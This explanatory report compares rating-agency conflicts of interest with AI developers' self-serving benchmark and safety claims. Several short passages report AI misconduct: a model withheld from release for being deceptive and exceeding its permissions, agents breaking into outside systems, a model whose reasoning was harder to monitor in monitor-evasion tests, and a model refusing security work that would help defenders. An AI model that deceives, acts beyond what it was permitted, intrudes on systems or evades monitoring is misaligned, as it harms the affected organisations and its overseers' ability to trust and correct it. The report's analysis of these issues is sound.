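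Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, added agencies that may lie. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with some probability. The agency's analysis correctly identifies which kind it is with a known level of accuracy, and the issuer pays only if it likes the proposed rating. An agency that gives a high rating loses some of its reputation if the investment then defaults. If its analysis says "bad", it therefore gains by reporting "good" when:

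fee > accuracy × chance that a bad investment defaults × cost to its reputation

Suppose the fee is $500,000, the analysis is right 80% of the time, and 10% of bad investments default. The agency has an 8% chance of getting caught if it lies, so it will do so unless a default would cost it at least $6.25 million in future business. If a boom reduces the default rate to 2%, that loss would have to be at least $31.25 million to deter it.

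In the model, ratings are therefore inflated more in booms, partly because defaults are rarer and partly because more investors take ratings at face value. They are also inflated more for issuers that bring in a lot of business. Two competing agencies produce more information than one, but they also let the issuer shop for the better rating, and for many values of the model's inputs, investors' money is better spent under a monopoly.

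### Evidence from structured finance

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for ratings shopping in the tranches that banks bought to put into CDOs. If an issuer bought only one rating, other agencies may have offered lower ones.

| Ratings | Share of tranches | Downgraded by January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 12.8% |
| Two | 59% | 16.2% |
| Three | 27% | 21.8% |

These raw figures are the opposite of what ratings shopping would produce, perhaps because riskier types of tranche had more ratings. With tranche type and year held constant, tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. Among AAA tranches, the gap was 13.8 points.

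Across the whole sample, tranches rated only by S&P were the most likely to be downgraded. At the time, S&P's model for CDOs of company debt assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which allowed larger AAA tranches. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on watch for possible rating changes. Only S&P had rated 14 of those deals. But shopping for a single lenient rating can't explain most of the downgrades of 2007 and 2008, because the great majority of tranches had two or three ratings.

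*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested the two explanations against each other on 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. If agencies kept to their standards and issuers merely shopped, a CDO rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should be safer than one with only one AAA rating. Investors seem to have believed this, since they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on CDOs that only one of the two had rated. For a typical deal, even a gap of 0.04 points was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, roughly three times the cost of another rating.

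CDOs with one rating were much less likely than those with two to suffer an "event of default", such as a missed interest payment or a failed test of the collateral. Their odds were between about an eighth and three-eighths as high, depending on the statistical model. The difference came mainly from CDOs issued in 2006 and 2007. But only 11% of the CDOs had a single rating, and these may have differed from the rest in ways the study couldn't measure.

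This seems to contradict Benmelech and Dlugosz, but they studied the bonds inside CDOs, and their ratings data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves and followed downgrades until June 2010. Issuers may have shopped for ratings on ordinary mortgage bonds, while agencies may have catered to issuers when rating CDOs.

For 716 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues also compared the two agencies' assumptions about each CDO's asset pool. On average, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30% and their default correlations by 57%. Yet across the wider sample, when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one rated it AAA, the other did too for 96% of tranches by value.

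The agencies reconciled these differences by making adjustments outside their models that depended on what the competitor's model allowed. When S&P's model allowed ten percentage points less AAA than Moody's, S&P added about seven points. When Moody's model allowed ten points less than S&P's, Moody's added about 3.5. As Griffin and Tang had found, CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Where S&P had originally considered the collateral riskier than Moody's did, it later downgraded the CDO further than Moody's did, consistent with its original view.

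Measurement error could explain some of this pattern, because the researchers had to reconstruct Moody's model from its documentation. If their version allows too little AAA for a CDO, Moody's will appear both stricter than S&P and more generous in its adjustment. This is less of a problem for S&P, where the effect was larger, because the researchers had most of its actual credit-model results.

Griffin and colleagues also quote testimony that banks applied this kind of pressure. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to say no to "just one particularly questionable deal". The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

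### Competition and large clients

Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied corporate bond ratings as Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P. According to Griffin and colleagues, they found that this competition made the two older agencies' ratings more generous and less reliable. They found no support for shopping, so the decline looks more like catering. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), who also studied corporate bonds, did find some shopping near the boundary between investment grade and junk, where one step on the scale matters most.

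Competition seems to have the opposite effect when the new agency sells to investors. Xia (2012) found that S&P's ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, especially for companies that were hard to analyse. An agency has to please issuers when it competes with Fitch for their business, but it risks looking foolish if its ratings are too high and investors can compare them with Egan-Jones's.

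Issuers that bring in more business also seem to get better treatment. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that agencies gave more favourable ratings to mortgage bonds from large issuers, and that these bonds then did worse. Investors partly recognised this and demanded higher interest from large issuers.

Before the crisis, a few banks provided most of the agencies' structured finance work. Bolton and colleagues cite SEC samples in which 12 banks arranged 80% of subprime mortgage deals and 11 arranged 92% of CDOs backed by them. Losing one of these banks would have hurt an agency far more than losing one of its many corporate clients.

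### Are investor-paid ratings better?

Griffin and colleagues cite two studies that favour investor-paid ratings. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) found issuer-paid ratings less accurate and slower to change than investor-paid ones, and Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2012) found Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings superior to issuer-paid ones.

Qin and Zhou compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* and found no overall advantage for either model. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and at best equally accurate. Differences between issuer-paid agencies can therefore matter more than who pays. But Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer multi-step downgrades, which helps investors who need early warning.

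Investor-paid agencies also face pressure to give generous ratings, because these let insurers earn a risky bond's higher interest while holding less capital against it. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, as we would expect if it was serving such clients. A similar pattern could also arise if an agency upgraded bonds because it thought the market had underpriced them.

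Investors can use both kinds of rating. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, found that investors demanded higher yields when a company's issuer-paid rating was above its investor-paid one. (James had worked for S&P as a paid expert in litigation over structured finance ratings.) If investors correct for inflated ratings in this way, those ratings cost them less, but a regulator or pension fund whose rules mention only the issuer-paid rating will still be misled.

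### The case for issuer-pays

The simplest argument for charging issuers is that everyone can then see the ratings for free. If agencies charged investors instead, small investors would probably lose access.

The agencies' main defence is that inflating ratings would damage their reputation. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes critics as arguing that issuer-pays distorts ratings to the extent that agencies' fear of losing their reputation, or of regulatory penalties, is too weak to prevent it. In a 2003 Federal Reserve paper, Daniel Covitz and a co-author tested whether concern for reputation was strong enough, using about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. They examined how far bond prices fell before a downgrade, which should show whether agencies were holding back bad news about clients, and concluded that conflicts of interest did not have an important influence. More recently,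 Sam Bonsall and other researchers at Penn State and elsewhere also found that concern for reputation restrained agencies when they rated corporate bonds.

This defence is fairly convincing for corporate bonds but not for CDOs. Company defaults are common enough to expose a careless agency within a few years, whereas a AAA tranche can look safe until the whole economy slumps.

In the crisis, ratings ranked risk correctly among bonds of the same type, but not across types. Defenders can also point out that BBB mortgage bonds failed far more often than AAA ones. But among bonds issued in 2006, AAA CDO tranches failed about as often as BBB mortgage bonds.

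In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) argues against replacing issuer-pays because he thinks S&P's analysts were simply bad at judging credit risk. Banks sold $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006 but almost none after 2007, which left S&P with no new subprime fees to win. If fees had been the main problem, he argues, S&P should then have quickly cut its ratings to realistic levels.

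S&P didn't cut its mortgage bond ratings nearly enough. In April 2008 the bank UBS predicted losses on 292 of the 400 mortgage bonds in widely followed market indices. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July UBS predicted that 257 bonds would lose all their principal. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade, and all 257 were eventually wiped out. Lucas himself published these forecasts at UBS, but market prices were consistent with them. By April the cost of insuring BBB− subprime bonds had reached 85% to 94% of their face value.

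Lucas is right that an agency can get ratings wrong without being paid to, but his evidence doesn't show that incompetence alone was the cause. The same banks still bought ratings for other bonds and may have resented mass downgrades. S&P also had reason to fear lawsuits if it admitted that its ratings had been badly wrong. His two explanations may also be connected, because he argues that S&P lost its skill at credit analysis after the issuer-pays model, together with rules that required ratings, let it earn money for decades without being good at it.

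### What changed after 2008

Most reforms targeted one part of the problem and left the others.

| Reform or proposal | What it should reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer pays in advance, whatever the rating | Inflating a rating to earn that fee | Shopping, and hopes of repeat business |
| Issuer must disclose every rating it requested | Shopping | Catering |
| More agencies | Dependence on three firms | More chances to shop |
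| An outside body assigns agencies to issuers | Shopping and catering | Little reward for accuracy |
| Regulators stop using ratings | Demand for high ratings from banks and insurers | Issuers' wish for cheap borrowing |

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three big agencies to agree that issuers would pay upfront. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from shopping for the best one, so Bolton and colleagues would also require publishing every rating an issuer requests. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into its analysis, so regulators may need to check its methods. Outside the model, an agency paid upfront still has a reason to please the issuer, because it also wants to rate the issuer's next deal.

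The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform of 2010, called for more disclosure of which ratings issuers had requested. Disclosure should deal fairly well with bias in honest agencies' ratings, because investors can work it out. It does less about catering, because investors can't tell a AAA rating based on secretly loosened standards from a sound one. Griffin and colleagues therefore want agencies to publish their assumptions, their fees and any discretionary changes to a model's result.

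The boldest proposal was to have an outside body, rather than the issuer, choose the agency at random, with the agency paid directly from the money the bond raised. The SEC published a study of assigned ratings in December 2012, but no such system followed, and in 2023 Lucas was still discussing it as a proposal. Random assignment would remove most of the reason to please issuers, but agencies that get the same amount of work however well they perform have little reason to improve. Giving more work to agencies with better records might solve this, though the record for AAA bonds would take many years to build.

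In 2006, Congress had also tried to increase competition among agencies by making it easier for new ones to win official recognition. Lucas cites critics who say this increased the competition to supply inflated ratings, as Bolton and colleagues' model would predict. He concludes that the rules introduced between 2006 and 2010 failed to improve ratings and that one of them made ratings shopping worse. This is more an informed judgment than a measurement, because he doesn't compare ratings before and after each rule.

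Removing ratings from regulation has gone further. According to Lucas, American regulators no longer use ratings to set banks' capital, or insurers' capital for mortgage-backed bonds. But Mandel (2020) points out in *Credit Rating Agencies* that when the Federal Reserve began lending to companies during the pandemic, its rules for which bonds it could buy still referred to the big agencies' ratings.

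Lucas would let agencies keep charging issuers but require them to balance those fees with revenue from selling credit research to investors. An agency whose research was useless would then lose income. This would keep ratings free to investors and reward skill, but investors who hold a bond may still prefer research that supports its price.

### Private credit in 2026

The same questions now arise in private credit, where funds and insurers lend directly to companies instead of buying bonds on a public market. When investors commission private ratings of these loans, few outsiders see the ratings, other agencies may never assess the same loan, and there is often no market price to show that a rating is out of date. The comparisons that exposed inflated ratings in 1974 and 2008 are therefore much harder to make.

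Private loans are also assets for which Skreta and Veldkamp would expect ratings shopping, because honest agencies can reach quite different conclusions about them. They warned that the next financial innovation could bring another round of inflated ratings if issuers kept obtaining ratings the same way. Fazeli's results suggest that agencies cater to investors who want high ratings, in which case having investors pay offers little protection.

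In March 2026, the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the 10% limit on revenue from any one client. The limit applies whether the client is an issuer or an investor, so it is better suited to private ratings than reforms aimed only at issuers are. But it doesn't help if many small clients all want the same thing.

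## Do AI developers' claims about their own systems lean in their favour?

AI developers probably make their systems look better than they are, mainly by choosing flattering tests and settings. But there is no good estimate of this bias across the industry, and direct comparisons with outsiders' results are mixed. Most of the evidence here concerns OpenAI, because its GPT-6 Astra model drew heavy scrutiny when it came out in September 2026. Other developers may be more or less biased.

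### What developers gain from different claims

Developers usually announce a new AI model with its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. High scores can help developers win customers and recruit engineers, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). High scores also impress investors, and OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027.

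A developer has an incentive to understate how dangerous its own models are. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, more dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards, so OpenAI can release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions if it finds that the model isn't dangerous.

| Claim | What the developer may gain | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The model is very capable | Customers, staff and investment | Capability too high |
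| The model is safe to release | Earlier sales and fewer restrictions | Risk too low |
| AI will soon be powerful and dangerous | Attention, investment and perhaps rules that burden smaller rivals | Dates too early, dangers too large |
| AI is speeding up the developer's own research | Investment, but also more safety precautions | Unclear |

A developer may therefore want the same skill to look impressive in its advertising and modest in its risk assessment.

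Alarming forecasts can also hurt the developers who make them. OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, have both called for an industry-wide slowdown. Florida's attorney general has since asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and challenged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to support the request, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

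### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Its creators tested Astra with two harnesses (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software that controls what tools a model can use and what it remembers. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations.

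| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% beside a score of 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. A footnote disclosed Astra's special settings but didn't mention that Sol had run without them. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the misleading comparison.

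OpenAI has a reasonable argument for using its own features. The standard harness throws away the oldest messages once a conversation passes 175,000 characters, so the model loses the record of what it tried earlier. Any developer can turn the features on, so a customer may well care more about the higher score. But OpenAI also reported that two such settings tripled its scores on this benchmark, which makes it harder to justify using them for Astra but not for Sol.

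The comparison with rivals has the same problem. OpenAI's announcement lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but according to The Next Web, the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness that let Opus 5 clear every level.

### Picking the best of several scores

OpenAI says each score in its announcement is the "maximum at any effort". On ARC-AGI-3, it could choose the best score from six effort levels. A draft it sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published version gives the 99.9% from the "high" setting. The switch added only 1.3 percentage points, but choosing the highest score can add more when scores are noisier.

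If six settings are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest of the six scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Rating shopping inflates credit ratings in the same way. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that this helps their marketing. People in the industry call the practice "benchmaxxing".

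A company can also choose which version of a model to test. In 2025 Meta denied boosting the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had changed several scores after publishing it. The table shows four of those scores, with the figures now on OpenAI's page.

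| Score | First version | Changed to | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on difficult mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol at exploiting recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on health questions | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

The first two changes made Astra look better, and the last two didn't. OpenAI has since reversed the first two, so this looks at least as much like a rushed launch as a deliberate attempt to mislead. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had made fixes so users could compare models properly. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said scores often shift in the final hours before a launch. He wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

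### Choosing the tests

OpenAI's announcement compares Astra with at least one other company's model on 27 measures. Astra has the best score on 21, ties on one and loses on five. Two of the losses are on combined indices that OpenAI didn't design. They come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. On the firm's Intelligence Index, Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

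OpenAI published these unflattering results itself, so it didn't hide every comparison it lost. The independent ranking also depended on the choice of tasks. Soon after the launch, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with harder tasks, and Astra then tied with Fable 5.1 for first place (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

One omission looks more suspicious. OpenAI left out GDPval, its own benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, as the blog Tech Trenches noticed. Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval and found that Astra did worse than Sol, by about 45 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. On that scale:

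expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(45/400)) ≈ 44%

So judges comparing the two models' work directly would prefer Astra's about 44% of the time. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* did report results, from a new version of GDPval. This time the new model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the original Astra. OpenAI may have skipped GDPval in September because it was already replacing the benchmark, but the timing is what one would expect from selective coverage.

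The November announcement also highlights benchmarks on which GPT-6.2 Astra set records. In late November, the model ranked only third on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a test of complex computer tasks, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Safety claims are harder to compare. The September announcement lists six safety measures, and five of them have no score for another company's model. Several are internal tests that outsiders can't run. For the one that measures hallucination, when a model makes things up, Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't even give the number of test items.

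On Artificial Analysis's hallucination test, Astra's rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%. On OpenAI's test, the rates were 4.2% and 12.2%. The tests differ, so the gap between their results doesn't show that OpenAI's figures are too low. Both tests suggest that Astra hallucinates less than Sol, but a reader who saw only the 4.2% might think the problem was nearly solved.

Developers sometimes pay for benchmarks too. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and apparently told its creator, Epoch AI, not to disclose this. The funding became public on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Epoch AI said that earlier models had scored less than 2%. Anyone who relied on the benchmark before that day couldn't have taken the funding into account, though the funding doesn't mean the score was wrong.

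### Research automation and forecasts

Developers' claims about automating their own research are especially hard to check. Anthropic has said that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, but Claude models also produced the ratings behind that figure. The trend could still be informative if the same model rated every month's work by the same standard. But if Anthropic keeps switching to newer models for the ratings, part of any rise may come from those models rating more generously.

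OpenAI likewise says it has built an automated "research intern". Outsiders would need to see much of the companies' internal work to test either claim.

The direction of bias in these claims is unclear. Automated research excites investors, but OpenAI's framework treats AI that can speed up AI development as a danger. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for this capability, and that the company expanded its monitoring in response.

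Anthropic has also made more modest statements. It found no sustained doubling of its research speed, a much less dramatic result than readers might expect from the 26% figure. According to Tech Trenches, none of 16 Anthropic employees thought Claude Opus 4.6 was likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But modest claims about this kind of ability can also suit a developer, if admitting to the ability would mean taking more precautions.

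Company leaders can be far less cautious. At the Astra launch, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said "welcome to the AGI era", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can. ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied some of OpenAI's best evidence, called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

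Some of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. ARC Prize uses a demanding definition, the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Differing definitions also complicate any comparison between company leaders' forecasts and those of independent panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. A leader who predicts AGI much earlier than a panel does may be more optimistic or may have an easier definition in mind.

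Even if everyone answered the same question, employees of AI companies would probably give earlier dates for advances in AI than outsiders would. People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to work on it, just as companies may hire banks whose analysts already admire them. A survey that separated answers by employer would therefore show a difference but not its cause. A more revealing survey would question the same people before they joined an AI company, while they worked there and after they left.

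### Statements against interest

Developers sometimes publish findings that seem to hurt them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack capability, the level above "high" in its framework. It then confirmed in OpenAI (2026), the safety documentation for Astra, that the model was its first at that level. A model is critical if it can do either of two things without much human help, according to OpenAI:

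- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal

The "critical" label is weak evidence that OpenAI assesses itself impartially. The finding did make Astra less useful, because the public version refuses advanced security tasks, including some that would help defenders, and OpenAI's extra safety checks can interrupt legitimate work. But it was also good publicity for a company selling powerful AI. OpenAI boasted in its launch announcement of a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.

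OpenAI also admits in the announcement that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI gains little commercially from saying this, though the admission appears well below the claim that Astra is the world's "most intelligent and aligned model".

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that the company does not always bend its safety tests towards release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but that in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

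OpenAI's losses were probably limited, however. It kept the underlying model for later versions, according to Engadget, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. It was also under heavy pressure because its agents had recently broken into several outside systems, including Australia's public health insurance system. A company under such pressure may be stricter with itself than usual.

### How do outsiders' scores compare?

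The most direct way to look for bias is to compare a developer's score with an outsider's score for the same model on the same test. Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, allows a few such comparisons. The first table covers OpenAI's figures for its own models and Anthropic's. They come from OpenAI's Astra announcement, R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) and AI Insight Log's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*. The outside scores come from two testing firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, whose scores are in *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) and *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026).

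| Version and model | Developer | OpenAI's figure | Outside figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 82.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 69.4% | 68.5% | +0.9 |
| 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 88.8% | 85.8% | +3.0 |
| 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 37.3% | 40% | −2.7 |
| 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57.9% | 59% | −1.1 |
| 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 55.8% | 52% | +3.8 |

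If OpenAI favoured itself, its figures should exceed the outside ones by more for its own models than for Anthropic's. On version 2.0 they did, by 8.6 percentage points. But on version 4.0, OpenAI gave Astra a 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis gave it a 7-point lead. Across the whole table, OpenAI's figures average about two points above the outside ones for both companies' models.

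Six comparisons are far too few to rule out a bias, and the harness can easily account for differences of this size. Artificial Analysis also tested Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where it scored 56%, so OpenAI's 57.9% falls between Artificial Analysis's two results. Version 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so each task is worth about 1.5 points.

Anthropic also reports higher scores for its own models than OpenAI reports for them. R&D World lists both companies' figures for three Claude models on version 2.1.

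| Model | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% |

Anthropic may have chosen a harness that suits Claude, or OpenAI may have published scores from one that doesn't suit it. Without an outside score for the same models, readers can't tell which company's figures are more accurate.

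Many developers don't run their rivals' models when comparing them with their own. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight reran the competing models under the same conditions, while 22 copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. Copying can put a developer at a disadvantage, because the rival may have chosen settings that favoured its own model. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party testing.

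The audit recorded how developers made their comparisons but didn't measure how far they inflated their scores, and it didn't cover closed models such as Astra. But because the models it covered are open, outsiders could rerun the published tests and calculate the average gap between the developers' scores and their own, much as researchers have done for analysts' forecasts.

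## Which lessons from finance apply to AI developers and their assessors?

Most of the lessons from finance about incentives apply to AI developers, but most of those about measuring and removing bias don't yet. Developers choose how to test their systems, what to publish and which outsiders to let in, so they have at least as much room to skew the results in their favor as a bank's analyst or a rating agency has. Researchers could measure bias in finance because they could check thousands of forecasts a year against what happened. They can rarely check claims about catastrophic AI risk this way, which also makes it hard to tell whether a reform has worked.

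### The findings one at a time

| Finding from finance | What it depends on | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts inflated recommendations more than next year's earnings forecasts | Some claims are harder to check than others | Yes. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but they can't easily check that a model is safe |
| An agency approved more AAA debt than its model supported | Staff can choose among several defensible assumptions | Yes |
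| Selective coverage made published forecasts too high | Forecasters can stay silent | Yes, unless a rule makes them publish |
| Managers talked forecasts down and then beat them | The company can move its target, and its audience looks only at the latest one | The first part, yes. The second is unclear |
| S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay | The party being judged chooses and pays the judge | Yes, for assessors that developers hire |
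| Bias vanished at banks that had to separate research from banking | Someone can separate the judge from the revenue | Only partly |

An AI tester chooses the harness, the number of attempts, and how much effort to put into elicitation, or drawing out everything the model can do. Most of these choices are defensible, as were many of the assumptions in CDO models. Low elicitation effort is especially convenient in a test for dangerous abilities, because a model that fails for lack of good instructions looks the same as one that can't do the task.

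Some of the best evidence on CDOs came from comparing two groups at one rating agency that used different inputs in the same rating model. An auditor could make a similar comparison at an AI developer. For example, OpenAI advertises its models' hacking scores and also has to judge their hacking risk, so an auditor could check whether a model was given better tools and more attempts when tested for the advertised scores than when tested for risk.

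Developers can also keep quiet about tests that went badly. McNichols and O'Brien could study analysts' silence because the companies that analysts dropped still reported their profits, but nobody outside an AI developer has a list of the tests it ran. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public learned of recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies announced them. Silence can also be unintentional. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three outside companies only months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its records.

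Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, recommends a registry for AI evaluations, similar to those for clinical trials, in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* If developers had to register each evaluation before they knew the result, outsiders could see which results were missing.

Safety thresholds resemble beatable forecasts because a developer writes its own and can rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The resemblance to the walk-down is only partial, because investors rewarded companies for beating a lowered forecast, while it isn't clear that anyone rewards a developer for meeting a loosened safety policy.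 A developer may also revise a threshold because it has learned more about the risk. An assessor could check how much the revisions matter by judging each new model against last year's thresholds as well as the current ones.

Payment by the party being judged may be an even bigger problem in AI than in credit ratings, because there are so few potential clients. An AI assessor paid only by developers would need at least 11 clients to meet the SEC's 10% limit on revenue from any one client, and there probably aren't that many companies building the most advanced models. The assessor could also earn money from other work, such as testing AI products for the businesses that use them.

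### Where the comparison fails

An AI developer judges itself, so its closest counterpart in finance is a company reporting its own profits, rather than an analyst judging a company that her employer wants as a client. Separating safety staff from sales staff might help, but both would still work for the company whose product is under review.

Financial auditing is an appealing but imperfect model for AI assessment. Freedman and Hadfield note that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, but those companies do pay their auditors. The American system also took decades to build, with major reforms after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Auditors can check accounts against shared accounting standards, while AI assessors have nothing comparable.

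Comparing insiders' judgments with outsiders' is an unreliable way to detect bias in AI risk assessments, because developers and outside assessors have unequal access to the model. In finance, affiliated and unaffiliated analysts could both study a listed company's accounts and later see what it earned. An AI developer that rates a danger lower than an outside assessor does may be biased, or it may know more. An assessor that finds less danger than the developer may have had less time with the model.

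The biggest difference is that claims about catastrophe rarely resolve. Suppose a developer says that each new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the true chance is 1 in 100. The chance of 50 releases without a catastrophe is:

if the developer is right: 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

if the true risk is ten times higher: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

Fifty safe releases would therefore be weak evidence of whether the developer had understated the risk. Narrower claims are easier to test. If a developer says its model can't escape from a test environment, a single escape disproves the claim, just as a default disproves the claim that a bond can't fail.

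There are also few cases to study. Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts, while only a handful of companies build frontier models (the most capable ones), and these companies often change their tests from one model to the next. Even a well-designed comparison of reformed and unreformed developers would probably detect only a very large bias.

### How assessors work now

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can access. Developers who give assessors deeper access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These developers can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

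Some assessors complain about their lack of independence. Fathom interviewed several who mostly test AI for the businesses that use it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, said it was "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator. She also said that in every project she works with the client to define good performance. This may be the only way to test an unusual product, but it lets the client influence the standard as well as choose the assessor.

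Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said that people will always suspect a "pay-for-play business" of losing its impartiality, and that accreditors are needed to check assessors. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said clients can't tell which assessors are competent. If so, a good reputation may bring an assessor little extra business. Reputation would then restrain assessors less than it restrained rating agencies, because investors could check the agencies' record on corporate bonds.

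### Audits with stated levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including how they use unreleased models internally, protect their data and make safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much an audit can establish.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
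| 2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes still less for granted and examines more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Monitors continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |
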